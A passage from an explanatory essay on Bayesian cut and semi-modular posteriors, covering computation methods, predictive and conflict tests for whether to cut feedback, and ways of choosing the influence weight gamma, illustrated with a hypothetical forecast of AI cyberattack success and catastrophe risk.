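*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller chooses a family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a cut posterior, Song and colleagues search only for the distribution of η given φ, minimising its average divergence from p(η | Y, φ) over draws of φ from the first module. The unknown p(Y | φ) adds the same amount to this average for every candidate distribution, so they can ignore it.

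The family of distributions limits how accurate the result can be. Carmona and Nicholls use *normalizing flows*, neural networks that reshape draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one, and their method also handles partial cuts. Song and colleagues also use flows, but their method needs only draws of φ, not the first module's data or model. They compared it with nested MCMC and with simpler parametric families such as the normal. The figures in brackets are Wasserstein distances from the nested MCMC result and can be compared only within a row.

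| Application | Parameters in φ and η | Nested MCMC | Flow | Simpler family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV and cervical cancer | 13 and 2 | 1.47 min | 1.22 min (0.12) | 1.10 min (0.78) |
| Causes of newborn deaths in Mozambique, one classifier | 20 and 5 | 5.4 min | 4.0 min (0.075) | 0.07 min (0.31) |
| Air pollution and heart disease in California | 42 and 2,737 | 330 h | 35 h (0.005) | 1.8 h (0.025) |

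The flow saved little time on the small problems and about 12 days on the largest. The simpler family was much faster there, but it was overconfident about the link between pollution and heart disease. A larger network can remove that sort of error, but longer optimisation doesn't. Song and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a big enough flow gets as close as desired to the cut posterior, but their upper bound on the required network size grows exponentially with the number of shared parameters.

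### The posterior bootstrap

Pompe and colleagues also propose a method that deliberately departs from the cut posterior's measure of uncertainty. When the two modules' data come from separate, independent samples, it works as follows:

1. Give each observation in Z a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and find the φ that maximises the weighted log-likelihood, plus a term for the prior.
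2. Hold that φ fixed, weight the observations in Y in the same way, and find the best η.
3. Record the pair and repeat with new weights.

The pairs centre on the same values as the cut posterior in large samples, but their spread reflects how much the two-step estimate would vary across repeated datasets. The two spreads differ when a model misspecifies the noise. Pompe and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the noise in the two modules was correlated and the second module's assumed noise level was too low. Z and Y came from the same units, so both steps shared one set of weights. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation to the cut posterior contained the target value of η in 90% of datasets and that of φ + η in 84%. The bootstrap intervals contained each target value in 94% of datasets.

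Each pair requires two optimisations, and different pairs can be computed in parallel. The theory relies on large samples, so it offers little support for a case like the HPV study, which has only 13 countries. In that study, the bootstrap gave wider intervals than the cut posterior. Pompe and colleagues suggest that the cut posterior may be preferable for small samples.

### Small models

A forecaster with a small model can skip most of these methods. If φ and η each take only a few values, as in the cyberattack case, the integral p(Y | φ) becomes a short sum, and the forecaster can compute the cut posterior exactly, without having to check a Markov chain for convergence.

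Plain two-stage simulation handles continuous quantities. Suppose φ has a uniform prior on 0 to 1. After three successes in five test runs, its distribution is Beta(4, 3), which spreadsheet software can sample. For each of 10,000 draws of φ, the forecaster computes prior times likelihood at 100 evenly spaced values of η, rescales the results to sum to one, and picks a value of η with those probabilities. This takes a million evaluations of a simple formula. The random error in any reported probability is at most about half a percentage point, plus a small error from the spacing of the grid. If p(η | Y, φ) is a standard distribution, as in the biased-data example, the forecaster can sample η directly without a grid. Plummer notes that direct draws of both parameters give independent samples from the cut posterior, and that the naive algorithm is also correct in that case.

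Grids are practical only when η has a few dimensions. With five dimensions and 100 values for each, every draw of φ would require 10 billion evaluations, so nested sampling is the better choice.

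## How can one tell whether cutting is justified?

The case for using the full posterior by default is strong. When every module is correct, it makes the best use of all the data, while a cut discards some of that information. Plummer acknowledges that the cut distribution is not a true posterior. Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022) defend cutting in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, but concede that it "is not Bayesian inference" and that it may remove too much information about φ. A critic could reasonably conclude that an analyst who distrusts a module should repair it instead of cutting its feedback.

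Repairing a misspecified sub-model is better than cutting when someone knows what is wrong and has the data to fix it. In the cyberattack case, a good survey of how often victims report attacks would provide the data needed. Without one, the forecaster still needs an estimate and has to choose between the full and the cut posterior.

### Answers to the objection

Jacob and colleagues use decision theory, treating a distribution over the unknowns as a tool for making predictions or decisions and judging it by its results under the process that generates the data. Given enough data, the posterior does best by this standard when the model is correct, but even the prior can do better than the posterior when the model is misspecified.

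In their example, the model treats each observation as normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The real observations have mean 0 and variance 2. Before any data arrive, the variance of the model's prediction is the prior variance plus the observation variance, 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true mean, and the variance of the prediction shrinks to 1, which is too small. From then on, the log probability of each new observation is on average 0.15 lower under the posterior's predictions than under the prior's. Over 100 observations, that typically makes the data more than 4 million times as probable under the prior's predictions as under the posterior's.

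So under a wrong model, extra data, including data from a second module, can make predictions worse. But the example doesn't favour cutting in general. Jacob and colleagues note that in other misspecified models a single parameter value predicts better than any mixture. The prior also predicted well here only because its uncertainty about the mean happened to make up for the missing noise, and the posterior was still the better choice for estimating the mean itself.

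Nicholls and colleagues address a different worry, which is that a cut might be an inconsistent way to learn. They work in a theory of belief updating that replaces the likelihood with a *loss*, a measure of how badly each parameter value fits the data. The update picks the distribution that minimises the average loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the result is Bayes' rule. To produce the cut posterior, the loss has to be

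loss(φ, η) = −log p(Z | φ) − log p(Y | φ, η) + log p(Y | φ)

where the last term cancels the feedback. The original theory covers only *additive* losses, for which the loss on two batches of data is the sum of the losses on each. The cut loss is not additive, because p(Y | φ) averages over beliefs about η, and the first batch changes those beliefs.

In the version of the cyberattack case where the builders give full reporting a probability of 95%, suppose the 20 attempts arrive in two batches of 10, with 2 reports in each. If the forecaster cancels the feedback from both batches using the original beliefs about η, the probability that φ is 0.6 rises from 87% to 98%, although a cut should leave it unchanged. If the forecaster instead cancels the second batch's feedback using the beliefs that the first batch produced, the probability stays at 87%, and every other estimate matches the one from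 a single update.

Nicholls and colleagues call a loss with this property *prequentially additive*, and prove that the theory extends to such losses. The cut update is therefore order-coherent, as *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) had already argued, and it is the optimal update for its loss. However, Nicholls and colleagues worked backwards from the cut posterior to find that loss, and they admit that this gives the discussion "a circular feeling". The proof also does not show that a cut brings estimates closer to the truth, because a forecaster who mistakenly cut the sound module instead of the suspect one would be just as coherent.

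Tan and colleagues prove that any two-module cut posterior solves an optimisation problem of this sort, including versions with other losses and other divergences. In the ordinary case, with φ fixed, the distribution of η that minimises the average of −log p(Y | φ, η) plus the divergence from the prior for η is p(η | Y, φ), and the minimum is −log p(Y | φ). Adding log p(Y | φ) makes the total zero at every φ, so the second module does not affect which values of φ are best.

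This result lets researchers apply existing theory about generalised posteriors to cut posteriors, and Tan and colleagues used it to derive their version with weaker priors. But the extra term is included to cancel the second module's influence, so the result describes a cut without justifying it. The same is true of the earlier argument that, among distributions that leave p(φ | Z) unchanged, the cut posterior is the closest to the full posterior. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* extends this argument to models with more modules. A reason to cut has to come from the data or from the purpose of the analysis.

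### Scoring the candidates

Jacob and colleagues propose a test based on data. An analyst scores a distribution by using it to predict the first observation, recording the log of the probability it gave to what actually happened, updating on that observation, and moving on to the next. The score is the sum of the logs, and higher is better. The test then has two steps:

1. Score each candidate distribution for φ on how well it predicts Z, and keep the best.
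2. Among the joint distributions that leave the winner's distribution of φ unchanged, choose the one that best predicts Y.

In the first step, the first module alone starts from the prior for φ, while the full model starts from p(φ | Y), the posterior given the second module's data. The comparison therefore measures whether starting with what Y implies about φ improves predictions of Z.

In the cyberattack case, with full reporting at 95%, the first module alone scores −3.9 on the five test runs and the full model scores −5.0. The test results were therefore three times as probable under the first module alone, which favours a cut. If the builders had correctly set η to one third, the full model would have scored −3.5, better than the first module alone, so the test can favour joint updating when the second module is sound. But the test assumes that the five runs are representative. If φ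 were really 0.2 and the system had been lucky in those runs, the scores would be the same and would favour the wrong method.

The second step often involves little choice. When the first module alone is selected in the first step, the cut posterior is usually the only candidate that keeps that module's distribution of φ.

Jacob and colleagues applied the test to the biased-data example, the HPV study and a simulated study of a treatment's effect. Scores are comparable only when they refer to the same data.

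| Study | Z: first module alone | Z: full posterior | Y: cut posterior | Y: full posterior | Y: second module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | −144.5 | −165.0 | −1,443.4 | −1,423.2 | −1,402.7 |
| HPV and cervical cancer | −64.8 | −74.9 | 11,176 | 11,285 | 11,289 |
| Treatment effect | −632.9 | −664.4 | −648.7 | −646.2 | −624.0 |

(The HPV scores on Y are positive because they omit a constant, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

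The first module alone predicts Z best in all three cases, so the test selects the cut posterior. In the HPV study, the gap of 10.1 means that the infection surveys were about 24,000 times as probable under the first module alone as under the full model.

The treatment study uses *propensity scores*, which are the probabilities that people with given characteristics receive a treatment. Researchers use them when treatment was not randomised, because treated and untreated people may then differ in other ways. Jacob and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with six characteristics each. The first module predicts who receives the treatment. The second sorts people into five groups by propensity score and estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome, allowing for differences between groups. The treatment had no effect in the simulation, but the outcome depended on the six characteristics in ways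 the second module could not represent. The cut posterior for the effect was centred near zero, while the full posterior shifted towards negative values.

One argument for cutting here does not depend on scores. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment before anyone can see the outcome, so the outcome does not affect a person's chance of treatment. A method that tries to imitate a randomised trial should therefore not use outcomes to estimate that chance.

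The scores can also help locate a fault in a larger model. Jacob and colleagues simulated a *meta-analysis*, a joint analysis of separate studies, with 30 studies of ten people each. The true average was 10 in one study and 1 in the other 29, and the standard deviation within every study was 1. Under the model, the averages scatter around zero, as in the simulation by Nott and colleagues. An average of 10 is less surprising if that study's measurements are very noisy, so the full posterior for the odd study had two peaks, and only the smaller one was near the truth. With each study's noise estimated from that study's measurements alone, the cut posterior had most of its probability near the true values.

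To compare the methods without using the true values, Jacob and colleagues predicted the last eight measurements in each study, one at a time, starting from that study's first two measurements and the data from the other 29 studies. The cut posterior did better on the one odd study, and the two methods did about equally well on the rest. An analyst with real data could compute the same pair of scores for each of the 30 studies and see which study to examine.

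The number of candidates doubles with each module that an analyst could cut or keep, so ten modules give 1,024 combinations to score. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) treats the distribution of each variable as a separate module, so a dataset with only ten variables can produce that many combinations. Jacob and colleagues suggest using practical knowledge of the problem to shorten the list.

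### Choosing the worse predictor of Y

In all three studies in the table, the full posterior predicts Y better than the cut posterior does, and the second module alone does better still. A forecaster who only wanted to predict Y would have no reason to cut.

In the HPV study, infection rates that aren't constrained by the surveys can take whatever values make the cancer counts fit the assumed line. Those values predict the cancer counts best, but they score −262.7 on the surveys, against −64.8 for the first module. They are no longer infection rates in any useful sense, so the slope η₂ no longer measures how cancer rises with infection, which was the purpose of the study.

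The test gives priority to Z because Jacob and colleagues assume that φ should mean what it means in the first module. The test's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which no score can establish, so an analyst has to decide what φ is for.

In the cyberattack case, a success rate of 0.2 with full reporting and a success rate of 0.6 with one-third reporting both predict 4 reports in 20 attempts. Either pair can be used to predict next year's reports if conditions stay the same. But if a new law makes every victim report, the first pair still predicts 4 reports, while the second predicts 12. To forecast what happens when conditions change, φ has to be the actual success rate, so it may be worth accepting a lower score on Y.

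*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* is more critical of predictive scores. It points out that the better-scoring method varies between examples, and that it's unclear how a predictive score accounts for bias in the parameters.

### Checking whether the modules conflict

Yu, Nott and Smith (2021), in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models*, propose a check that looks directly at φ. It asks whether Y moves the estimate of φ further than it should if both modules were right:

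1. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(φ | Z, Y) and p(φ | Z).
2. Draw φ from p(φ | Z) and η from its prior, and simulate a new set of Y from them.
3. Measure the same divergence with the simulated Y, and repeat many times.
4. Find the share of simulated divergences that are at least as large as the real one.

A very small share means that the two modules contradict each other. In the biased-data example, Yu and colleagues ran 100 simulations, and the real divergence was far larger than any of the simulated ones. With the sample averages from Jacob and colleagues' version of the example, the exact probability of a shift that large is less than one in ten billion.

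The check is much weaker when the trusted module has little data. In the cyberattack case, Y lowers the probability that φ is 0.6 from 87% to 27%. If both modules were right, a shift at least that large would still occur about 11% of the time, mainly because the five test runs leave a 13% chance that φ is 0.2. By the usual 5% standard, the check would not flag a conflict, even though the builders' confidence in full reporting may be badly misplaced.

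A conflict between the modules does not show which one is at fault. The calculation starts from p(φ | Z), but an error in the test runs could produce the same disagreement as an error in the reporting rate. The forecaster therefore needs some other reason to trust one module more.

The check requires a new posterior for every simulated dataset, so Yu and colleagues use fast approximations. *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (2022) adapts the check to models that analysts can simulate but whose likelihood they can't calculate. It saves time by fitting one approximation and reusing it for all the simulated datasets.

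More data do not always show whether cutting is justified. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* studies errors in the second module that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, a mathematical device for representing errors that stay about as large as the sampling noise. Under such errors, standard tests cannot reliably detect which posterior is more accurate, however large n becomes. The choice then depends on how the full posterior's bias compares with the cut posterior's wider spread. Tests are most useful for large errors, which an informed analyst may already suspect.

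### Can one trust the stated uncertainty?

Pompe and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the cut posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Its centre approaches the φ that best fits Z, paired with the η that best fits Y given that φ. The full posterior's centre approaches the pair that best fits both datasets together. The two pairs agree when the model is correct but can differ when it isn't.

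Pompe and colleagues give an example in which Z has mean φ, and the second module is the line Y = φ + ηx plus noise. The true mean of Z is 0. The line that actually generates Y is 1 + x, so the two modules need different intercepts, but the model forces them to share one. Their formulas give these limits:

| | φ | η |
|---|---|---|
| Cut posterior | 0 | 1.50 |
| Full posterior | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Value that generated the data | 0 | 1 |

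The cut posterior gets φ exactly right, but its slope estimate is further from the truth than the full posterior's. With φ held at 0, the model fits a line through the origin to data whose intercept is 1, and a steeper slope partly compensates for the missing intercept.

When φ and η are single numbers and both modules have n observations, the cut posterior's variance for η in large samples is approximately

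Var(η) ≈ (1/n) × [ 1/J₂ + R² / (J₁ J₂²) ]

J₁ is the information that one observation in Z carries about φ, J₂ is the information that one observation in Y carries about η when φ is known, and R measures how strongly the best-fitting η depends on φ. As in the biased-data example, the second term is the uncertainty passed on from φ. In the example, J₁ = 1, J₂ = 2 and R = 1, so the variance is 0.75/n. With 1,000 observations, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 1.45 to 1.55, and its centre is about 18 standard deviations from the true slope. The interval misses the true slope because the formula measures uncertainty about the two-step target and leaves out the target's distance from the truth.

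Pompe and colleagues show that if the first module is correct, a 95% interval for φ from the cut posterior contains the true value about 95% of the time in large samples, whatever is wrong with the second module. The intervals for η are reliable only under further conditions, even when the aim is to cover the two-step target. It is enough that each module describes its own noise correctly and that the errors in Z and Y are unrelated. When Pompe and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets that met these conditions, the intervals for η contained the target in 93% of them, slightly more than in their simulation with correlated noise. The intervals for φ contained the true value in 95% of datasets in both simulations.

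*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* reaches a similar result for model errors roughly as large as the sampling noise. Only the cut posterior's intervals for φ have the right coverage. The coverage of the cut posterior's intervals for η, and of the full posterior's intervals for both parameters, can be wrong by an amount the analyst cannot know. This matters for a harm estimate, which depends on η as well as φ.

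### Outcomes that are rare or have never happened

Predictive scores require observed outcomes. There are none for AI catastrophes, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Suppose one harm module gives a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 90% under the first and 99% under the second, a difference in log score of only 0.09. It would take about 330 such years for the record to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

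The lack of a test is more serious because a record with no events can still affect φ. Suppose a harm module implies a yearly chance of catastrophe of 30% if φ is 0.6 and 10% if φ is 0.2. Five years without a catastrophe are then 3.5 times as probable under the lower value, and the full posterior reduces the probability that φ is 0.6 from 87% to 66%. This reduction is correct if the harm module is right, but if the module exaggerates how easily a capable system causes a catastrophe, the forecaster becomes less worried about capability without good reason.

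The first step of Jacob and colleagues' test still works here, because it only has to predict the test runs, but it provides little evidence. The first module alone makes the five test results 1.7 times as probable as the full model does. Even if unlimited further tests confirmed that φ is 0.6, this ratio could not rise above about 2.3, because it only measures how far Y had shifted the starting odds. The conflict check is also inconclusive, because a shift as large as the one from 87% to 66% would occur about 22% of the time even if both modules were right.

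Smaller, more frequent events provide more data for testing a module. A forecaster can score a module on attempted attacks, reported incidents or losses from ordinary crime, and a module that predicts these badly deserves less influence. Good scores on common events are weaker evidence about how well the module predicts catastrophes. The score is a sum over observations, so a module can do well by predicting the many small losses even if it is wrong about the rare large ones.

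Simulation can help when observations cannot show whether a cut is justified. A forecaster can write down several ways in which the harm module might be wrong, simulate data from each with a known φ, and compare the errors of the cut and full posteriors. For the biased-data example, the equivalent calculation gave the largest bias at which the full posterior is still more accurate. With a similar threshold for a harm module, the forecaster would know how wrong the module has to be before cutting improves accuracy, but would still have to judge whether it is that wrong.

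## Can a suspect module's influence be reduced instead of removed?

A cut keeps the suspect module's errors out of the estimate of φ, but it also discards any information that module's data could have added. When the errors are small, this loss outweighs the benefit. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* proves that, for such errors, the cut posterior's estimate of φ is unbiased in large samples, but the full posterior's estimate has the smallest possible variance.

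A *semi-modular posterior* gives the suspect module partial influence. The influence parameter γ (gamma) sets how much, from 0 for the cut posterior to 1 for the full posterior.

### Drawing η twice

*Semi-Modular Inference* defines such a posterior in two steps:

1. Raise the suspect module's likelihood to the power γ, and draw φ together with an auxiliary copy of η, written η̃, from the resulting posterior.
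2. Discard η̃, and draw η from p(η | Y, φ) with the likelihood at full strength.

The distribution in step 1 is

p_γ(φ, η̃ | Z, Y) ∝ p(φ) p(Z | φ) × p(η̃ | φ) p(Y | φ, η̃)^γ

A power of 0.1 makes each observation in Y count as a tenth of an observation. With γ = 0, the last factor equals 1 for all parameter values, so step 1 draws φ from p(φ | Z) and the two steps together sample from the cut posterior. With γ = 1, step 1 draws φ from p(φ | Z, Y) and the two steps together sample from the full posterior.

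Step 1 needs the copy because the likelihood of Y depends on η as well as φ. If the analyst kept that value of η, a low γ would also weaken Y's influence on the estimate of η. At γ = 0, η would stay at its prior, whereas a cut still uses Y to estimate η. Drawing η afresh lets the analyst discount Y when estimating φ and still use all of it when estimating η.

Like the cut posterior, the result is order-coherent, but it is ordinary Bayesian inference only if γ = 1. Nested sampling also works here, with an ordinary MCMC run for step 1.

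In the biased-data example, the formulas for normal distributions give these estimates. The true values are φ = 0 and η = 1.

| γ | φ: estimate (standard deviation) | η: estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.06 (0.10) | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 (0.10) | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 (0.08) | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.49 |
| 1 (full) | 0.52 (0.07) | 0.47 |

Halving the power γ barely reduces the suspect module's influence. The feedback term has a variance of 0.01 + 0.001/γ, where 0.01 comes from the overconfident prior for the bias and 0.001/γ from the noise in the biased sample. Setting γ to 0.5 is like having 500 biased measurements instead of 1,000, which only raises the variance from 0.011 to 0.012.

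The meaning of γ also depends on the version of the method. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* lists several, including one by Nicholls and colleagues that raises the feedback term p(Y | φ) to the power γ. In the biased-data example, that version estimates φ as 0.36 at γ = 0.5, while an equal mixture of the cut and full posteriors gives 0.29. A reported value of γ is therefore ambiguous unless the version is also given.

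### When a middle value is best

The same example shows what partial influence can gain. Let b be the true bias and P the precision of the feedback term, which is 1/(0.01 + 0.001/γ). Over repeated samples with φ = 0, the estimate of φ has an average squared error of

[ 100 + P² (b² + 0.001) ] / (101 + P)²

This is smallest when P is about 1/(b² + 0.001), so the biased sample should get the weight it would have if its variance were the squared bias plus the sampling variance. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

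| True bias | Cut (γ = 0) | γ = 0.05 | Full (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.175 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 67 | 227 |

Where the cut and full posteriors have equal error, a γ of 0.05 reduces that error by about a quarter. It has the lowest error of the three for biases between about 0.13 and 0.26. For a bias of 1, however, it does much worse than a cut, and even the ideal γ, about 0.001, would improve on the cut by only 1%. A fixed middle value is therefore not a safe default, because the right γ depends on the size of the bias, which the analyst doesn't know.

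### A weight calculated from the two posteriors

*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* estimates the right amount of influence from how far apart the two posteriors are. It uses the mixture version, which draws φ from

(1 − γ) p(φ | Z) + γ p(φ | Z, Y)

and then draws η from p(η | Y, φ) as usual. For a single φ, the weight is

γ = (cut variance − full variance) / (cut mean − full mean)²

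The weight is capped at 1 and is 0 unless the full posterior is the narrower of the two. With several parameters, the variances are summed and the denominator is the squared distance between the two sets of means. The numerator measures the precision gained by including Y, and the denominator roughly measures the bias that including it would add.

In the biased-data example, the numerator is 0.0047 and the denominator 0.216, so γ is 0.02 and the estimate of φ is 0.07, close to the cut. (In the cyberattack case, the full posterior for φ is wider than the cut posterior, so the formula gives γ = 0.)

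The paper compares methods by their *posterior risk*. The analyst picks a loss, such as the squared distance from the true parameters, and averages it first over the posterior and then over repeated datasets. A posterior scores badly if its centre is wrong or if it is unnecessarily wide. The main theorem covers model errors about as large as the sampling noise. Under certain conditions, the mixture's risk is then never higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the bias. The paper concludes that the cut posterior's point estimates are *inadmissible*, meaning that another estimator is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some.

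For squared error, the theorem requires the extra variance caused by cutting, summed over all parameters, to be more than twice the extra variance in any single direction. That takes at least three directions, so the theorem doesn't cover a model with one shared parameter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and simulations often showed gains without it.

The guarantee against the full posterior is much weaker. It holds only when the full posterior adds at least as much squared bias as it removes in variance, so the full posterior is already no better than the cut. If the suspect module is nearly right, the mixture should improve on the cut, but the full posterior may still beat the mixture. If the module is badly wrong, the distance between the posteriors stays large as data accumulate while the variances shrink, so γ goes to 0 and the mixture becomes a cut.

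The clearest figures come from a simulation of 100 groups of measurements, similar to the grouped examples in earlier sections. The target is the spread of measurements within one group whose average is an outlier. The outlier becomes less extreme as the groups get larger. The table gives the posterior risk over 500 datasets, multiplied by 100.

| Measurements per group | Outlier's average | Cut | Full | Mixture | Average γ |
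|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With five measurements per group, the formula correctly gave the full posterior no weight. In the other rows, the mixture's risk was 10% to 27% lower than that of the better posterior alone.

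A second example, from archaeology, has no known true values, so it shows only which weights the formula produces. Researchers want to know whether early Mesopotamian cities fed themselves by farming more land less intensively as they grew. The trusted module infers how heavily farmers manured their crops from nitrogen in ancient grain, and the suspect module relates manuring to settlement size. The formula gave a full cut for the effect of settlement size, which is the main question, and weights from 0.2 to 1 for five site-specific effects in the same model. Weights in the HPV study similarly ranged from near 0 to 1, depending on which country's infection rate was the target.

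So a model has no single correct γ. An analyst who needs one joint distribution for several quantities has to decide which quantity matters most or define a loss that combines them.

Although the mixture improves accuracy, its intervals can be badly wrong. In the paper's altered version of the biased-data example, with one shared parameter and half of the second sample contaminated on average, nominal 95% intervals contained the true φ in 94% of datasets for the cut posterior, 48% for the mixture and none for the full posterior. With five shared parameters, the mixture's coverage rose to about 82%. A forecaster who wants a best estimate might reasonably use the mixture, but one who has to report a reliable range for φ should prefer the cut posterior.

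### Choosing γ with held-out data

*Semi-Modular Inference* estimates, for each γ on a grid, the average log probability that the semi-modular posterior would give to new data from both modules, and chooses the γ with the highest estimate. It computes the estimates with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, and with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), an approximation that doesn't need a new fit for every observation. The two methods agreed well. If the model is correct and the data are informative, the best γ should be close to 1.

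The choice of what to predict still matters. In the HPV study, anyone who cares about infection rates would pick the wrong end of the scale if they used a score based on the cancer counts alone.

A grid is practical for one γ but not for many, since ten values for each of 30 possible cuts would make 10³⁰ combinations. Carmona and Nicholls instead train a neural network that takes a list of γ values and approximates the corresponding posterior, so one training run covers every setting. They used it on a problem with 30 possible cuts.

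*Semi-Modular Inference* describes another approach, information matching, in a version Holmes and Walker designed for a single model with its likelihood raised to a power. It sets the power by matching the expected gain in information from prior to posterior. This is a sensible way to correct a posterior that is too narrow, since in a single model the power generally affects the posterior's width and not the value it converges to. In a semi-modular posterior, γ also moves the estimate of φ, as the biased-data example shows. Matching information gains doesn't directly address that bias, so prediction or posterior risk seems a better guide for choosing γ.

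*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* explains why the analyst can't give γ a prior and infer it from the same data like any other unknown. γ describes how the analyst learns and isn't part of the process that generated the data. Turning the powered likelihood back into a proper model for the data doesn't help either. For normal data, this gives another normal model with more noise, so estimating γ would amount to estimating the noise level.

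Held-out data avoid the problem, because there is then a real unknown, which is the γ that would perform best on new data from the true process. The method fits the semi-modular posterior to a training set and uses a separate calibration set to update a prior for γ. It can score the calibration set in two ways:

- A *product* score predicts each calibration observation separately and adds up the logs. It targets prediction, and under standard conditions the posterior for γ narrows in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of calibration observations.
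- A *pooled* score predicts all the calibration observations jointly. It targets estimation, and favours values of γ whose posterior gives high density to the best-fitting parameter values.

The pooled score does not converge on a single γ as the calibration set grows. Unlimited calibration data would determine the best-fitting parameters exactly, but the analyst would still have only one training set for comparing values of γ. In the biased-data example, learning that φ is 0 would favour γ = 0 over γ = 0.05 by more than 300 to 1, but over γ = 0.01 by only about 2.4 to 1.

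The best value of γ is often exactly 0. The usual normal approximation then fails because γ can't be negative, but the product-score posterior can narrow faster, in proportion to 1/J. An analyst can carry the remaining uncertainty about γ through to φ and η instead of picking one value. The paper reports that the resulting posteriors beat ordinary Bayesian inference on simulated test data.

### A separate γ for each part

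A model may have several doubtful parts that are wrong to different degrees. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* gives each part its own γ. A *copula* describes how variables move together, separately from how each one is distributed. The distribution of one variable on its own is called its *marginal*. With d variables, the model is

F(y₁, …, y_d) = C( F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d) )

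Each marginal Fⱼ turns a value into a percentile, and the copula C gives the joint distribution of the percentiles. The copula's parameters correspond to φ, and each marginal has its own ηⱼ.

A badly chosen marginal produces wrong percentiles, which distort the estimated dependence. A full cut replaces them with ranks, which need no model. The 30th smallest of 999 values, for example, gets a percentile of about 0.03. For values in between, the method uses approximately

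γⱼ × (percentile from the fitted marginal) + (1 − γⱼ) × (percentile from the rank)

Continuous weights also avoid a search through every combination of cuts. They allow *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a smooth curve to the scores found so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. In a simulation with 15 variables, some of them misspecified, 100 tries were enough to find weights that scored better than both the fully cut posterior and the full posterior. The error in the estimated correlation matrix was 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the fully cut posterior and 0.34 for the full posterior.

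Choosing weights by intuition can make some estimates worse, as a smaller simulation showed. It used 100 datasets, each with 1,000 observations of two variables, and the model was correct except for the second marginal. The obvious choice, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0, improved the estimates of the dependence and of the faulty marginal but worsened the estimate of the *correct* marginal. The full posterior had underestimated the dependence between the two variables, which partly protected the first marginal from errors in the second. Correcting the dependence removed some of that protection. On a score of the whole model's fit, values strictly between 0 and 1 beat all four combinations of cutting and keeping.

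The main application uses daily data from January 2022 to June 2025 on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, and on the yields of American corporate bonds with high (AAA) and medium (BBB) credit ratings. The selected weights were 1.00 for the VIX, 0.61 for AAA yields and 0.00 for BBB yields, consistent with how well each assumed marginal fits its histogram.

The weights changed the conclusion about dependence. One measure compares the chance that AAA yields are in their lowest tenth when volatility is in its highest tenth with the chance that yields are in their highest tenth when volatility is in its lowest tenth. The two chances differed by less than 0.01 under the full posterior, by 0.15 under the fully cut posterior and by 0.21 under the semi-modular one. The researchers consider the asymmetry more plausible because investors tend to move into safe bonds when markets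 panic. The asymmetry is also closer to the pattern in the raw data.

This can't be checked against a known true answer. The aim was to estimate dependence, but the score used for selection measured how well the three marginals fitted, on the same observations used for fitting. The exact weights are also not very reliable. If a marginal is correct, its ranks and its fitted percentiles agree in large samples, so γⱼ makes almost no difference and the data can't determine it. A weight of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that a module is sound.

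### When there are no data to hold out

To select γ by prediction, the analyst needs a score that reflects the purpose of the analysis and spare observations from the same process as the quantity to be forecast. Many modular problems lack such observations. In the HPV study, for example, dropping even a few countries would noticeably weaken the fit.

The weight based on posterior risk needs only the two posteriors, not held-out data. Other researchers have suggested choosing the mixture weight with a conflict check of the kind described in the last section, which also needs no held-out data. But both methods rely on the trusted module being right about φ. If that module's sample happens to be misleading, the formula will treat the gap between the posteriors as bias in the suspect module and discard good data.

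The analyst still has to judge how wrong the suspect module might be, and γ is an awkward scale for expressing that judgement. In the biased-data example, setting γ to 0.05 has the same effect on φ as increasing the prior standard deviation of the bias from 0.1 to 0.17. An analyst who finds biases of that size plausible should use the wider prior and the full posterior, which would also improve the estimate of η. Partial influence is more useful when the analyst suspects an error but can't describe it well enough to model.

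In that case, showing the results for a range of γ values is better than defending one. If the decision is the same for every γ from 0 to 1, the choice doesn't matter. Evenly spaced values need a check first, though. With the powered likelihood in the biased-data example, about 70% of the movement in φ happens between 0 and 0.1, so a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would miss how φ changes there.

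## How do existing AI risk models join their parts?

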